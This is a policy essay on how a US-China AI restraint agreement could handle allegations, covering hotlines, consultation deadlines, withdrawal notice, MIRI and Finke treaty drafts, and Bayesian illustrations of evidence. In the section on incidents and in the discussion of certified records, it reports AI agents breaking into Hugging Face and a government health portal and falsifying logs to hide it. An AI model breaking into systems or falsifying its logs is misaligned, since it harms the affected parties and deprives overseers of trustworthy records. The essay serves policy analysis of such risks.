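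The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test ban, replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. It added that the network can detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) quoted the finding as proof that the accusation was "completely groundless", but did not mention the detection limit. Because the network can't reliably identify a test of a few hundred tonnes, the finding is little evidence against a test of that size.

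The American evidence became public on 17 February, when Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that station PS23 in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near China's Lop Nur test site, according to the transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO then confirmed that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said that this data alone was not enough to assess their cause confidently. Six days later, Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion", according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

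These experts were mostly interpreting one signal from PS23, a station that belongs to the CTBTO's own network, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told Brumfiel, in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), that the ratio of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But he could neither confirm nor deny a test because the signal was weak and came from a single station. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence.

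Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of data with a more sensitive method and found 30 events in an area about 750 kilometres across, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggests that most came from mining and other industry. An analyst still needs to review the events, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test. But they do show that a small tremor on that date is weak evidence by itself. The case depends on whether this tremor looks like an explosion, and then on whether the explosion was nuclear.

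Decoupling makes the allegation harder to refute. Dando said that an ordinary explosion of this magnitude would equal perhaps tens of tons of TNT, while a decoupled one could equal hundreds of tons or even a kilotonne. A weak signal is therefore consistent with both a small natural event and a large, well-hidden test. If the seismic record is four times as likely after a test as after a natural event, someone who initially put the probability of a test at 5 percent should raise it to 17 percent, and someone who began at 20 percent should raise it to 50 percent. Secret intelligence could justify much more confidence, but outsiders cannot use it until they see it.

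The treaty includes ways to investigate such a claim, but nobody can use them until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. In the meantime, Yeaw has used the allegation to defend President Trump's policy of returning to testing on an "equal basis", and China says Washington invented it for that purpose. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. This may help with future allegations, but China's alleged test was more than six years ago.

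### Rules that an agreement could adopt

A restraint agreement could require a government to state each claim exactly and give its confidence in that claim as a range of probabilities. In the Chinese case, "an event occurred", "it was an explosion" and "it was a nuclear test" should have different probabilities. The Cuban case lacked an estimate of the chance that the brigade was new. For a report of self-improving AI, the separate claims might be that the system exists, that it works with little human help, that the work breaks the agreement, and that the work began on a certain date.

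The confidence required should depend on the action. Suppose an inspection lowers a party's payoff by 0.05 whatever it finds, and raises it by 0.4 if it exposes a real breakout in time. The inspection is then worthwhile if the probability of a breakout is above 12.5 percent, so one signal is enough to justify it, while leaving the agreement still requires 79 percent. A single standard of proof would prevent worthwhile inspections or let parties leave on too little evidence.

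The agreement should also count sources by origin. A government that makes an allegation would have to disclose, at least to the analysts, where each piece of evidence came from, and reports that trace back to the same witness or sensor would count as one. A second source is most useful when it would go wrong for different reasons than the first. Electricity records, for example, could support a whistleblower's account, because a disgruntled employee could not easily falsify both. Some governments will refuse to disclose a secret source. They can still rely on it privately, but it should not count toward the agreement's standard of proof.

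A named body should do the analysis, under a deadline that fits the response window. In 1997 the CIA judged the event first and its director convened outside experts only later, which took up part of the 80 days. The analysts should report how strongly the evidence favours a violation and let each government combine that with its own starting estimate of how likely a violation is. They should also report how likely their methods were to detect a real violation, so that nobody can present a weak search as proof of innocence.

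Finally, an unconfirmed allegation should expire. One signal raises the probability of a real programme from 5 to 17 percent, and continued monitoring that finds nothing should bring it back down. If monitoring has a 30 percent chance each month of exposing a real programme and never produces a false finding, four months without a finding bring the probability to 4.8 percent, so a four-month expiry would be reasonable. But in Gan's example, the least monitoring that deters cheating in month 12 would produce only about 0.045 findings a month, and the same reduction would take about 31 months. An agreement with such weak monitoring cannot justify letting allegations expire quickly unless each one is first investigated more intensively.

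When an allegation expires, any special measures based on it should end, but analysts should keep the evidence. If a new, independent signal appears, they can reopen the case and weigh it alongside the earlier evidence and the months in which monitoring found nothing.

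## Hotlines and incident channels

A government with a worrying report can ask its rival what is going on before it asks experts to weigh the evidence. An incident channel lets it do so at any hour, but the two governments have to settle practical matters in advance.

In the month-12 example, an office in the worried country sends the question, and it needs authority to do so without waiting for a summit. The receiving office has to reach both its country's leaders and people who understand AI research. Both offices need codes that prove a message is genuine, because a forged confession could end the agreement. They also need to know what happens if nobody replies.

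Governments use hotlines to send alerts about trouble of their own, such as an AI agent that has broken into foreign computers, and queries about something they suspect on the other side. The month-12 report calls for a query, but governments have designed these lines mainly for alerts and explanations.

### The Cold War lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments opened a direct line in August 1963 to keep such delays from causing a war that neither leader wanted. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding from a hasty phrase or a poor interpreter. Only the two ends held the encryption keys, so each side could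 tell that a message was genuine, and operators sent test messages every hour.

Lyndon Johnson used the hotline on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to investigate an Israeli attack on the American ship *Liberty*. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could watch where the aircraft went, so Moscow did not have to rely on his word. A government explaining what its AI laboratory is doing has no equally visible evidence to offer.

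In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Each also had to give notice of missile launches beyond its territory in the other's direction. Either side could request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents. This provision is the closest Cold War precedent for asking a rival about an AI breakthrough, although the agreement did not oblige the other side to answer.

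The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with warships and aircraft that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and the navies reported incidents through their attachés in the two capitals. Officers also met every year to compare accounts of the incidents. These reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, probably because they were professional, narrow and almost unknown to the public. Both navies had also witnessed each incident, whereas only one side knows what happened inside an AI laboratory.

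The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle routine notices instead of emergencies. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the location, movement and status of their weapons. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, it stopped sending these notices but said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Routine notices give analysts the kind of baseline that the CIA lacked in Cuba in 1979. For AI, they could cover planned training runs and research projects close to the agreement's limits.

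A notice also has to reach the people who would raise the alarm. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the information never got to Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and the alarm reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

In 1998, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, China did not answer American calls on it after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China left it dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after the United States shot down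 a Chinese balloon in 2023. China never formally suspended the line, but it cancelled several related military talks over Pelosi's visit.

Some of this silence was deliberate. Chinese officers have long suspected that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and that belief would give China's government a reason not to answer.

The 48-hour delay matters less for breakthrough news than for accidents. An escaped agent can do a lot of damage in two days. In Gan's model, a government has about 52 days to respond to secret work that began in month 12, so a two-day delay is tolerable. But the delay would use up a third of the six days available if the work began in month 18.

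Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommend putting an AI channel in civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military channels more easily. That would probably help, but civilian channels can also fail, as the hotline between the two countries' leaders did in 1999 and 2001. They also want the offices running the channel to exchange routine messages between emergencies, as the risk reduction centres do.

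*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS report, proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information, set procedures for notifying incidents and review each incident. Godek and Elmgren model it on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea, and argue that regular meetings with a narrow scope can last. But China cancelled those talks in August 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. That 20-month gap is longer than any response window in Gan's baseline.

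### The channel agreed in September 2026

The United States and China announced an AI channel after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They had begun discussing one when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost identical, but it uses "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and reports that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

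President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it for systems far smarter than people. In an emergency, a Chinese official who received an American message about an "SI incident" might not know which meaning the sender intended.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese text also mentions a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, so a worried government may eventually have two lines it could use.

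Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, in remarks prepared for a New York audience. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent mentioned no obligation for either government to answer questions about its own laboratories.

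Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it does not mention the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the meeting.

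The following day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not describe them or give a date. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. A president who believes this has incentives closer to those in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt.

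Bessent was more specific that day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear command, but it restricts how armies use AI, not AI research.

The Shenzhen meeting produced political support for the channel but no public rules for it. The channel is also vulnerable to trade disputes. Bessent worked out the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and the two men also run their countries' trade talks. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The leaders met anyway, which is encouraging, but a query sent through trade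 negotiators could easily be used as leverage in the next dispute over tariffs or chips.

### Whether a research advance is an incident

An escaped agent is clearly an incident that such a channel should cover. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not an attack.

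A rival's research advance is much harder to fit into an incident channel. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The system in the month-12 report may be working as its designers intended, and it has not yet hurt anyone. Karson and Koh also exclude intelligence exchange and wider disputes about AI governance from the channel, and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms.

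These exclusions make sense because an alert about an escaped agent helps both countries, which gives each a reason to keep the line open, whereas a query about a secret laboratory is an accusation. Officials who receive several such queries may stop answering alerts too. A restraint agreement should therefore give breakthrough queries a separate procedure, with a legal duty to answer, even if the same staff and equipment handle both queries and alerts. Karson and Koh's channel is voluntary, which suits accident reports but would let a suspected violator say nothing.

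### Triggers, staff and company reporting

Most proposals for the new channel start from harm that has already happened. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that anything affecting nuclear command should reach the leaders quickly. Her research category comes closest to covering self-improving AI, but it would apply only if the system did something its developers did not expect.

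Triolo also argued that both governments first need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such laws, a company might take days to tell its government that its AI agents had broken into foreign computers, or might never tell it. If China asked Washington about the break-in before the company reported it, American officials could sincerely but wrongly deny American involvement.

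Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator. The American risk reduction centre already combines skills in this way, with a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy.

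Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* questions whether either government has suitable people to staff a hotline. CAISI knows the most about testing models, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. American security agencies have more authority but less experience with frontier models, and China has no evaluator with clear authority. If that is right, an American official who receives a query about a company's secret project might have to rely on the company to provide the answer voluntarily.

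The 2024 talks in Geneva show how easily governments can send the wrong people, though accounts differ on who they were. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe American technical experts meeting Chinese political officials. Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked technical expertise, and adds that the channel did not continue after the American president changed. A hotline that depends on the leaders' friendship could also end when one of them leaves office. According to CNA, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge.

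Sceptics think even these proposals ask too much. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of technical methods, with no negotiation over limits and no agreed red lines until the two sides trust each other more. They would allow a promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

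This is a strong reason not to expect the present channel to support a pause. It matters less under a restraint agreement, because two governments that had accepted limits and inspections would already have overcome much more distrust than a duty to answer questions requires. They should therefore negotiate the query procedure as part of the agreement rather than assume that the 2026 channel will develop into one.

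### How much an answer is worth

Suppose two independent signals have raised the worried government's estimate of the chance that its rival has a secret programme to 46 percent, as in the earlier example. It asks the rival, which denies having one. If a violator would deny it 95 percent of the time and an innocent government 99 percent, the estimate falls only to 45 percent. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a cyber line at the risk reduction centres to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, and although the line worked, Russia kept denying responsibility.

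A query is more useful if it asks for something that an innocent government can provide more easily than a guilty one, such as prompt access for inspectors. If an innocent government would grant access 80 percent of the time and a violator 20 percent, letting inspectors in lowers the estimated probability of a violation from 46 to 17 percent, even before they find anything. A refusal raises it to 77 percent. An offer of access should count for less, since a violator could make one and then stall.

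Silence can be informative too, but only on a line that normally works. Assume that a violator would ignore the query 40 percent of the time. If an innocent government would also ignore it 30 percent of the time because of political quarrels, silence raises the estimated probability of a violation only from 46 to 53 percent, which is hardly worth acting on. If daily tests and a legal duty to reply cut the innocent government's figure to 10 percent, silence raises the probability to 77 percent. All these percentages are illustrative, but they show why routine traffic is valuable on an emergency line.

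### What a breakthrough query should contain

The table sets out a query that the government in the month-12 example could send. The dates and deadlines are suggestions.

| Part of the query | Month-12 example |
|---|---|
| Authentication | A numbered message from the designated office, with a code that the receiving office can check and terms from a shared glossary |
| Separate claims | The system exists; it improves itself with little human help; the work began around month 9 |
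| Rule at issue | The clause that the work would break |
| Confidence | A range of probabilities for each claim |
| Place and period | The laboratory or group of data centres, and the months in question |
| Answers requested | True, false or not yet known for each claim, and whether the government already knew of the work |
| Evidence requested | Records of chip use, training runs and AI agents' activity, and a date for inspectors to check them |
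| Conduct while waiting | Confirmation that the sender's laboratories remain paused, and a request for the same assurance |
| Deadline | Acknowledgement within one day, an answer within five, and a challenge inspection if none arrives |

The five days match the time MIRI's draft treaty allows for answering an inquiry, and they would leave about 47 of Gan's 52 days for everything else. "Not yet known" has to be an acceptable first answer, because a government may need time to question its own companies. It should come with a date for a full answer, so that a government can't use it to avoid answering.

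Separating the claims lets a government admit part of the report. It might reply that the system exists but people still direct the research, or that the work is real but the agreement permits it. The dispute would then shift from whether a secret laboratory exists to a question of definition, which experts can discuss.

A query that names a building and a date also shows a violator what the other side knows and perhaps who its source is. The violator can then delete records or move the work. Triolo likewise thinks the 2026 channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Requiring all laboratories to keep tamper-resistant records at all times would help, because the worried government would not have to identify its target to preserve the evidence. That government could also name several sites in one query to hide which one it suspects.

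A government could abuse that last option by sending many queries to map its rival's research. The agreement could give each side a fixed number of queries a year and require at least one stated piece of evidence for each. To guard against lying in the answers, companies could certify their records to their own government under criminal penalties for false statements, and a named official could sign the reply. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so an honest official could still sign a false answer. Inspectors would have to compare the records with evidence that neither the company nor its AI controls, such as a data centre's electricity use.

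## Consultation periods and notice of withdrawal

A rival may answer a query late, vaguely or falsely, and the worried government then has to decide how to behave while it seeks a better answer. A consultation clause settles part of that decision in advance by requiring talks first. A withdrawal clause requires a government that has decided to leave to announce its departure and keep to the limits until the notice period ends.

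### The parts of a consultation clause

The trigger for consultations should be easy to meet, because governments most need to talk when the evidence is poor. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state can demand clarification of anything that makes it doubt another's compliance, including merely ambiguous matters. The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, does not require even a suspected violation. A state can ask about "unusual and unscheduled activities" of another's forces away from their normal peacetime locations, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). A similar trigger in an AI agreement would cover a rival's advance that broke no rule.

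The clause also has to specify who attends. In the month-12 example, it should require the accused country to send an official who can order the laboratory to open its records and a scientist who can explain them. The agreement should treat their absence as a refusal and state the consequences in advance.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state must supply enough information to resolve the concern and explain how the information does so, so a bare denial is not enough. Under the Vienna Document, the state that asks must also give the cause of its concern and, as far as it can, the type and location of the activity.

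A standstill forbids the worried government to restart its laboratories during the talks. If it bound only that government, it would favour a cheat, so it should bind the accused government as well. The accused laboratory should have to stop the disputed project, keep its records and leave its chips where they are. A general duty to obey the agreement's limits is not enough, because the accused may claim that the project falls within them. An innocent laboratory would lose some working time under this freeze, and a government could make accusations just to delay its rival's permitted research. The freeze therefore needs a maximum length, and each government should be able to demand only a few a year.

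Consultation can end when inspectors report, when both governments are satisfied, or on a fixed date. A government that wants to stall can delay the first two, so the clause needs a fixed date. The clause must also state what each party may do afterwards. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state whose concern remains unresolved after 60 days can request a special session of all members, which may recommend measures. It can ask earlier if the matter is urgent. In month 12, a party to an AI agreement with the same rule would have to ask before the 60 days were up, because on Gan's figures the whole response must fit into 52 days.

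### Deadlines in treaties and proposals

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys how states can leave arms control and environmental agreements, and proposes exit terms for an AI agreement. The table sets some of these terms beside deadlines for answering another party's concerns. (Finke gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, but Article X of the treaty requires three.)

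| Agreement | Duty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Explain unusual military activity | 48 hours |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Clarify a concern | 5 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Answer a request for clarification | 10 days |
| NPT | Give notice of withdrawal | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Give notice of withdrawal | 90 days |
| Finke's AI proposal | Give notice of withdrawal | 4 months |
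| ABM Treaty (missile defences) and INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | Give notice of withdrawal | 6 months |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Give notice of withdrawal | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | Give notice of termination | 2 years |

All the deadlines for answering would fit into 52 days, but none of the notice periods would. If the leader in Gan's model had to serve its full notice before restarting and faced no other delay, three months' notice would be short enough only until about month 7 of the pause, and four months' notice until about month 4, based on interpolation between Gan's catch-up times. Six months' notice would be too long from the first day.

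### The Vienna Document before the invasion of Ukraine

Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document on 11 February 2022, when Russian forces were massing near its borders. Russia had 48 hours to explain the purpose, exact location and end dates of its activities and to identify the units and equipment involved, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. The Baltic states had just sent Belarus a similar query without success, according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022).

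The deadline passed without an answer. On Sunday, Ukraine asked to meet Russia and all the other participating states within another 48 hours, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022). Russia circulated a letter after the deadline, but Ukraine rejected it as late and lacking substance, the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne reports.

Russia then refused to attend the consultation meeting. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, responded by requesting a joint session of the organisation's two regular decision-making bodies, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. The session took place on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, and Ukraine's delegation told the OSCE that Russia had stayed away from that too.

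The procedure took Ukraine from its first question to a session of all the member states in only a week, but it did not oblige Russia to stop moving troops in the meantime. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022) estimated that Russia had 169,000 to 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Some of the increase came before Ukraine's query, and the two estimates may not count the same forces, but the procedure clearly did not halt the build-up.

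Russia's refusals were also hard to interpret. Ukraine had used the same procedure in April 2021, and Russia never followed the resulting recommendations, according to the Ukrainian envoy quoted in Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*. Russia did not invade that spring. When a government usually ignores such procedures, another refusal is weak evidence of what it plans to do.

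The Vienna Document could not have prevented the war, because no duty to talk can restrain a government that has decided to attack. Its procedure did give other governments a dated public record of Russia's refusal to explain itself. Similar deadlines could achieve more in an AI restraint agreement if failing to answer or missing a meeting automatically triggered an inspection.

### What MIRI's Articles XI and XV require

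Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers disputes. In month 12, the worried government would notify the other country of its concern and inform the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The other country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify the matter. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the worried government could ask the Council to rule on the dispute and approve a challenge inspection. Once the Council called for an inspection, the other country would have 24 hours to grant access.

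Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's ruling. Because the Council's two members act by consensus, an accused member could also block the ruling, just as it could veto an inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the designers' earlier version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council that could approve inspections by majority vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement quicker to change. However, a dispute between the Council's only two members could make action under the agreement much slower.

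Article XI has no separate standstill, but nothing suspends the limits on AI, so the worried government may not restart its laboratories. However, if it has credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, another article lets it act against its rival's programme, with sabotage or military force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before acting. They accept that no agreement can prevent a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

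Article XV lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording comes from earlier arms treaties and leaves open who judges the events. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the others certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must give up or disable every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After it withdraws, the others may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence.

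A government that gave notice in month 12 because it feared being overtaken would therefore have no large AI clusters left by month 24. Scher and colleagues intend withdrawal under Article XV to be useless for catching up, because one country's departure could start a race. But this means a frightened government can restart its laboratories only by breaking the agreement, and if it does that, it has little reason to give its rival any notice.

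Scher and colleagues recognise that penalties may not deter such a government, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger barriers that a treaty could include. Each country could hold a switch that permanently shuts down the other's clusters, new chips could need approval from several countries to keep running, or the main data centres could be located in third countries that could seize them. These barriers would make an exit harder to exploit, but a shutdown switch would also let a government do permanent damage in response to a false report.

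### Finke's fixed term and four months' notice

Finke assumes a weaker agreement, in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power used to train an AI system and no party can switch off another's chips. Apart from minor material costs, a party's main reason to comply is its reputation. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

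Before then, a party could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so a participant that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training.

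That calculation depends on early warning. If the participant learned of the construction two months late, the outsider could train above the cap for two months before the participant was free to respond. The scenario also differs considerably from the month-12 report, in which the rival is a participant and already has its data centres. After that report, the worried government could restart in month 16 with all its chips under Finke's terms, which are far better for it than MIRI's. But its 52 days would have run out more than two months before the restart.

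Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because outsiders might develop frontier AI, and would leave it out if none of them had a realistic chance of doing so. Even without the clause, parties might be able to leave. The general law of treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the participants could qualify.

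Because the term is fixed, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand, and companies that want it to lapse know when to lobby. Finke suggests that the limits may have to cover such preparations, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

### When a cheat uses the talks to advance

Every day of consultation helps a government that is secretly developing AI, unless the standstill really stops the work. A fixed deadline limits the gain, and an inspection that starts during the talks reduces it further. Suppose the worried government allows 15 days for consultation, 25 for an inspection and 20 to restart its laboratories. These steps take 60 days if done one after another, eight more than the government has in month 12. If the inspection begins on the same day as the consultation, the total is 45 days.

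The Chemical Weapons Convention already works roughly like this. States should try to clarify a matter among themselves first whenever possible, but they can demand an inspection at any time, and the Executive Council's deliberations may not delay it. The Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping one takes a three-quarter majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Copying this rule into MIRI's draft would remove the accused country's veto, but if the United States accused China, a two-member Council would have nobody left to vote. The agreement would need more Council members or a neutral body to screen requests.

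### When an anxious party prepares to race

While it waits, the worried government will want to recall researchers, test idle clusters and arrange electricity for them. These preparations can make it easier to keep waiting, because if they cut the restart from 20 days to 10, the government can give inspectors ten more days. But its rival may see them as the start of a breakout and begin preparing too.

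The agreement could list the preparations that either side may make during a consultation and require each side to declare them. The list might include recalling staff and testing hardware, but training any model would remain forbidden. Inspectors would confirm that nobody had gone further, and both sides would stand down afterwards. Each side could then see how far the other's preparations had gone. Preparation would still carry some risk, because a government that means to break out also benefits from a faster restart.

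A list like this cannot control preparations whose benefits outlast the talks, such as stockpiling chips. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore allows the Council to cap AI chip production, so that no party can build a stockpile that would help it race after withdrawing.

### When the talks end without a finding

When the consultation deadline passes, the parties may still disagree about what happened, so the agreement needs a default outcome. But a simple default can be abused. If the limits stay in force whenever there is no finding, an accused government can avoid consequences by stalling. If the accuser is instead released from the limits, it can escape them by rejecting every answer the accused government gives.

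It would be better to make the outcome depend on how the parties behaved. If the accused government refused access or missed its deadlines, the accuser should be allowed to take limited countermeasures without proving a violation. If inspectors got the access they asked for and found nothing, the limits should continue and the allegation should begin to expire. An inconclusive inspection with full cooperation could lead to closer monitoring for a fixed period. A technical body would have to certify whether each side had cooperated, but cooperation is usually easier to establish than the existence of a secret AI system.

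### Why AI needs shorter periods, and what they cost

Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention's 10-day limit for answers and halved it because digital developments spread so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. Nuclear treaties can allow more time because a state that leaves the NPT may still have to produce material and build weapons. A state that left the ABM or INF treaty still faced its rival's existing arsenal. In an AI pause, the chips and data centres already exist, and someone can copy a stolen model in hours.

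Short deadlines make honest mistakes more likely, because a government may need several days just to find out what its own companies are doing. They can also make a late answer weaker evidence of a secret programme. Suppose, for illustration, that the worried government puts the chance of such a programme at 46 percent, and that a guilty rival would miss any deadline 60 percent of the time. If an innocent rival would miss a ten-day deadline 10 percent of the time and a two-day deadline 40 percent of the time, a late answer raises the estimate to 84 percent under the ten-day deadline but only to 56 percent under the two-day one.

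A shorter period also leaves less time for experts to correct a mistake, as they did over 80 days in 1997, or for a government to change its mind, as North Korea did in 1993 when it suspended its withdrawal from the NPT before the notice ran out. An agreement can keep some of the benefits of a longer one by setting different deadlines for different tasks. The Vienna Document's 48-hour deadline is reasonable because an army should already know where its units are. A laboratory can likewise freeze a project and hand over existing records of chip use within a day or two, while its government takes longer to explain them.

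Those deadlines would still have to shorten during the pause. By month 18, Gan's figures leave only six days for the whole response. MIRI allows five days for an answer and 24 hours for access, which would use up all six days before an inspector had examined anything.

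## Inspections and technical bodies that test a claim

Inspectors can only indirectly test the month-12 report's allegation that a laboratory's system improves itself. They can measure how much computing power the laboratory uses for AI research, what share of the research its AI systems do, and how much the research has sped up. These three figures can support different conclusions about the same laboratory.

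### Compute, automation and speed

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on automation in its own research, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading (AL4) means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction in more than 90 percent of the work. It had not reached AL5 in any area.

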